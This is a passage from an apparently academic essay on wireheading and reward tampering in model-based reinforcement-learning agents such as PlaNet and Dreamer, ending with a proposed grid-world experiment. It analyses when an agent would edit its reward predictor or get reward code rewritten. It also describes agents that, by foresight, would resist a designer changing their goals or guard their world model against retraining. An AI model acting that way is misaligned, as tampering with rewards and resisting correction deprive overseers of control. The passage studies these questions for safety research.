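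Some agents might want to alter the predictor itself. Suppose an agent could edit its predictor to output 10 for everything. An agent that maximizes the environment's reward would refuse, because it needs an accurate predictor to find reward. An agent that scores the future with its present predictor gains nothing, because the edit doesn't move the targets. It also has a reason to refuse if it foresees that its edited self would wander aimlessly. Only an agent that maximizes the scores its predictor will give when each future step arrives would make the edit. No planner described so far does this. PlaNet scores every imagined step with its present predictor and doesn't model its own training, so it behaves like a TI-ignoring agent towards that predictor.

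Cohen calls tampering with a known reward function a "phantom" problem for model-based agents. An agent given its reward function doesn't need to model it, and without a model of it can't plan to change it. He still expects such an agent to falsify the observations fed to the function, or to build other agents that do. His argument applies to PlaNet's predictor but not to the environment's reward code. If the images show the panel and the records include rewards that followed its use, PlaNet can learn to score the panel highly without any notion of its own predictor. It would then try to get the reward code rewritten, guided by an unaltered predictor.

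The foresight that makes an agent resist correction can also keep it from wireheading. Hibbard says that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, which he values now. DEDRA could reason the same way about the lever if she understood that pulling it would shift her desires from T1 to the signal. She would avoid the lever, and for the same reason she would avoid a designer who wanted her to stop caring about T1.

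An agent of this kind may also need to protect its world model. Even when a function is fixed, as LeCun's proposed intrinsic cost is, retraining the encoder can change which situations the function favors. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that foresaw this would have a reason either to keep its world model unchanged or to adjust its reward function to match the new model.

### What an experiment would need

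None of these arguments comes with an experiment on an agent like PlaNet or Dreamer, which learns its world model and its reward predictor from data. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* says that demonstrations of wireheading in general are limited and that work on reward hacking is the closest substitute. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents in small grids, includes a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with one of about 10¹⁶. The demonstration illustrates the theory that a reward maximizer would use such a tile, but it does not test whether training produces a reward maximizer. Everitt and colleagues leave empirical tests of their designs to later work.

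Their grid of rocks and diamonds is published as code, so a researcher could train PlaNet in it with the two tiles visible in the image. One version would learn from records in which the rewards for rocks and diamonds sometimes changed, and the other from records in which they never did. The first should learn to step on the tile that makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, because its predictor would have been trained on the rewards that follow. The theories make different predictions about what a more capable agent would do after training on the second set of records, and PlaNet can't settle the dispute because it never acts in order to learn. An agent like DreamerV3-XP would be a better subject because it seeks out states where its reward predictions disagree. If it stepped on the tile once, collected the extra reward and kept going back, the researcher could remove the exploration bonus,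 restore the original records and retrain the predictors to see whether the visits stopped.
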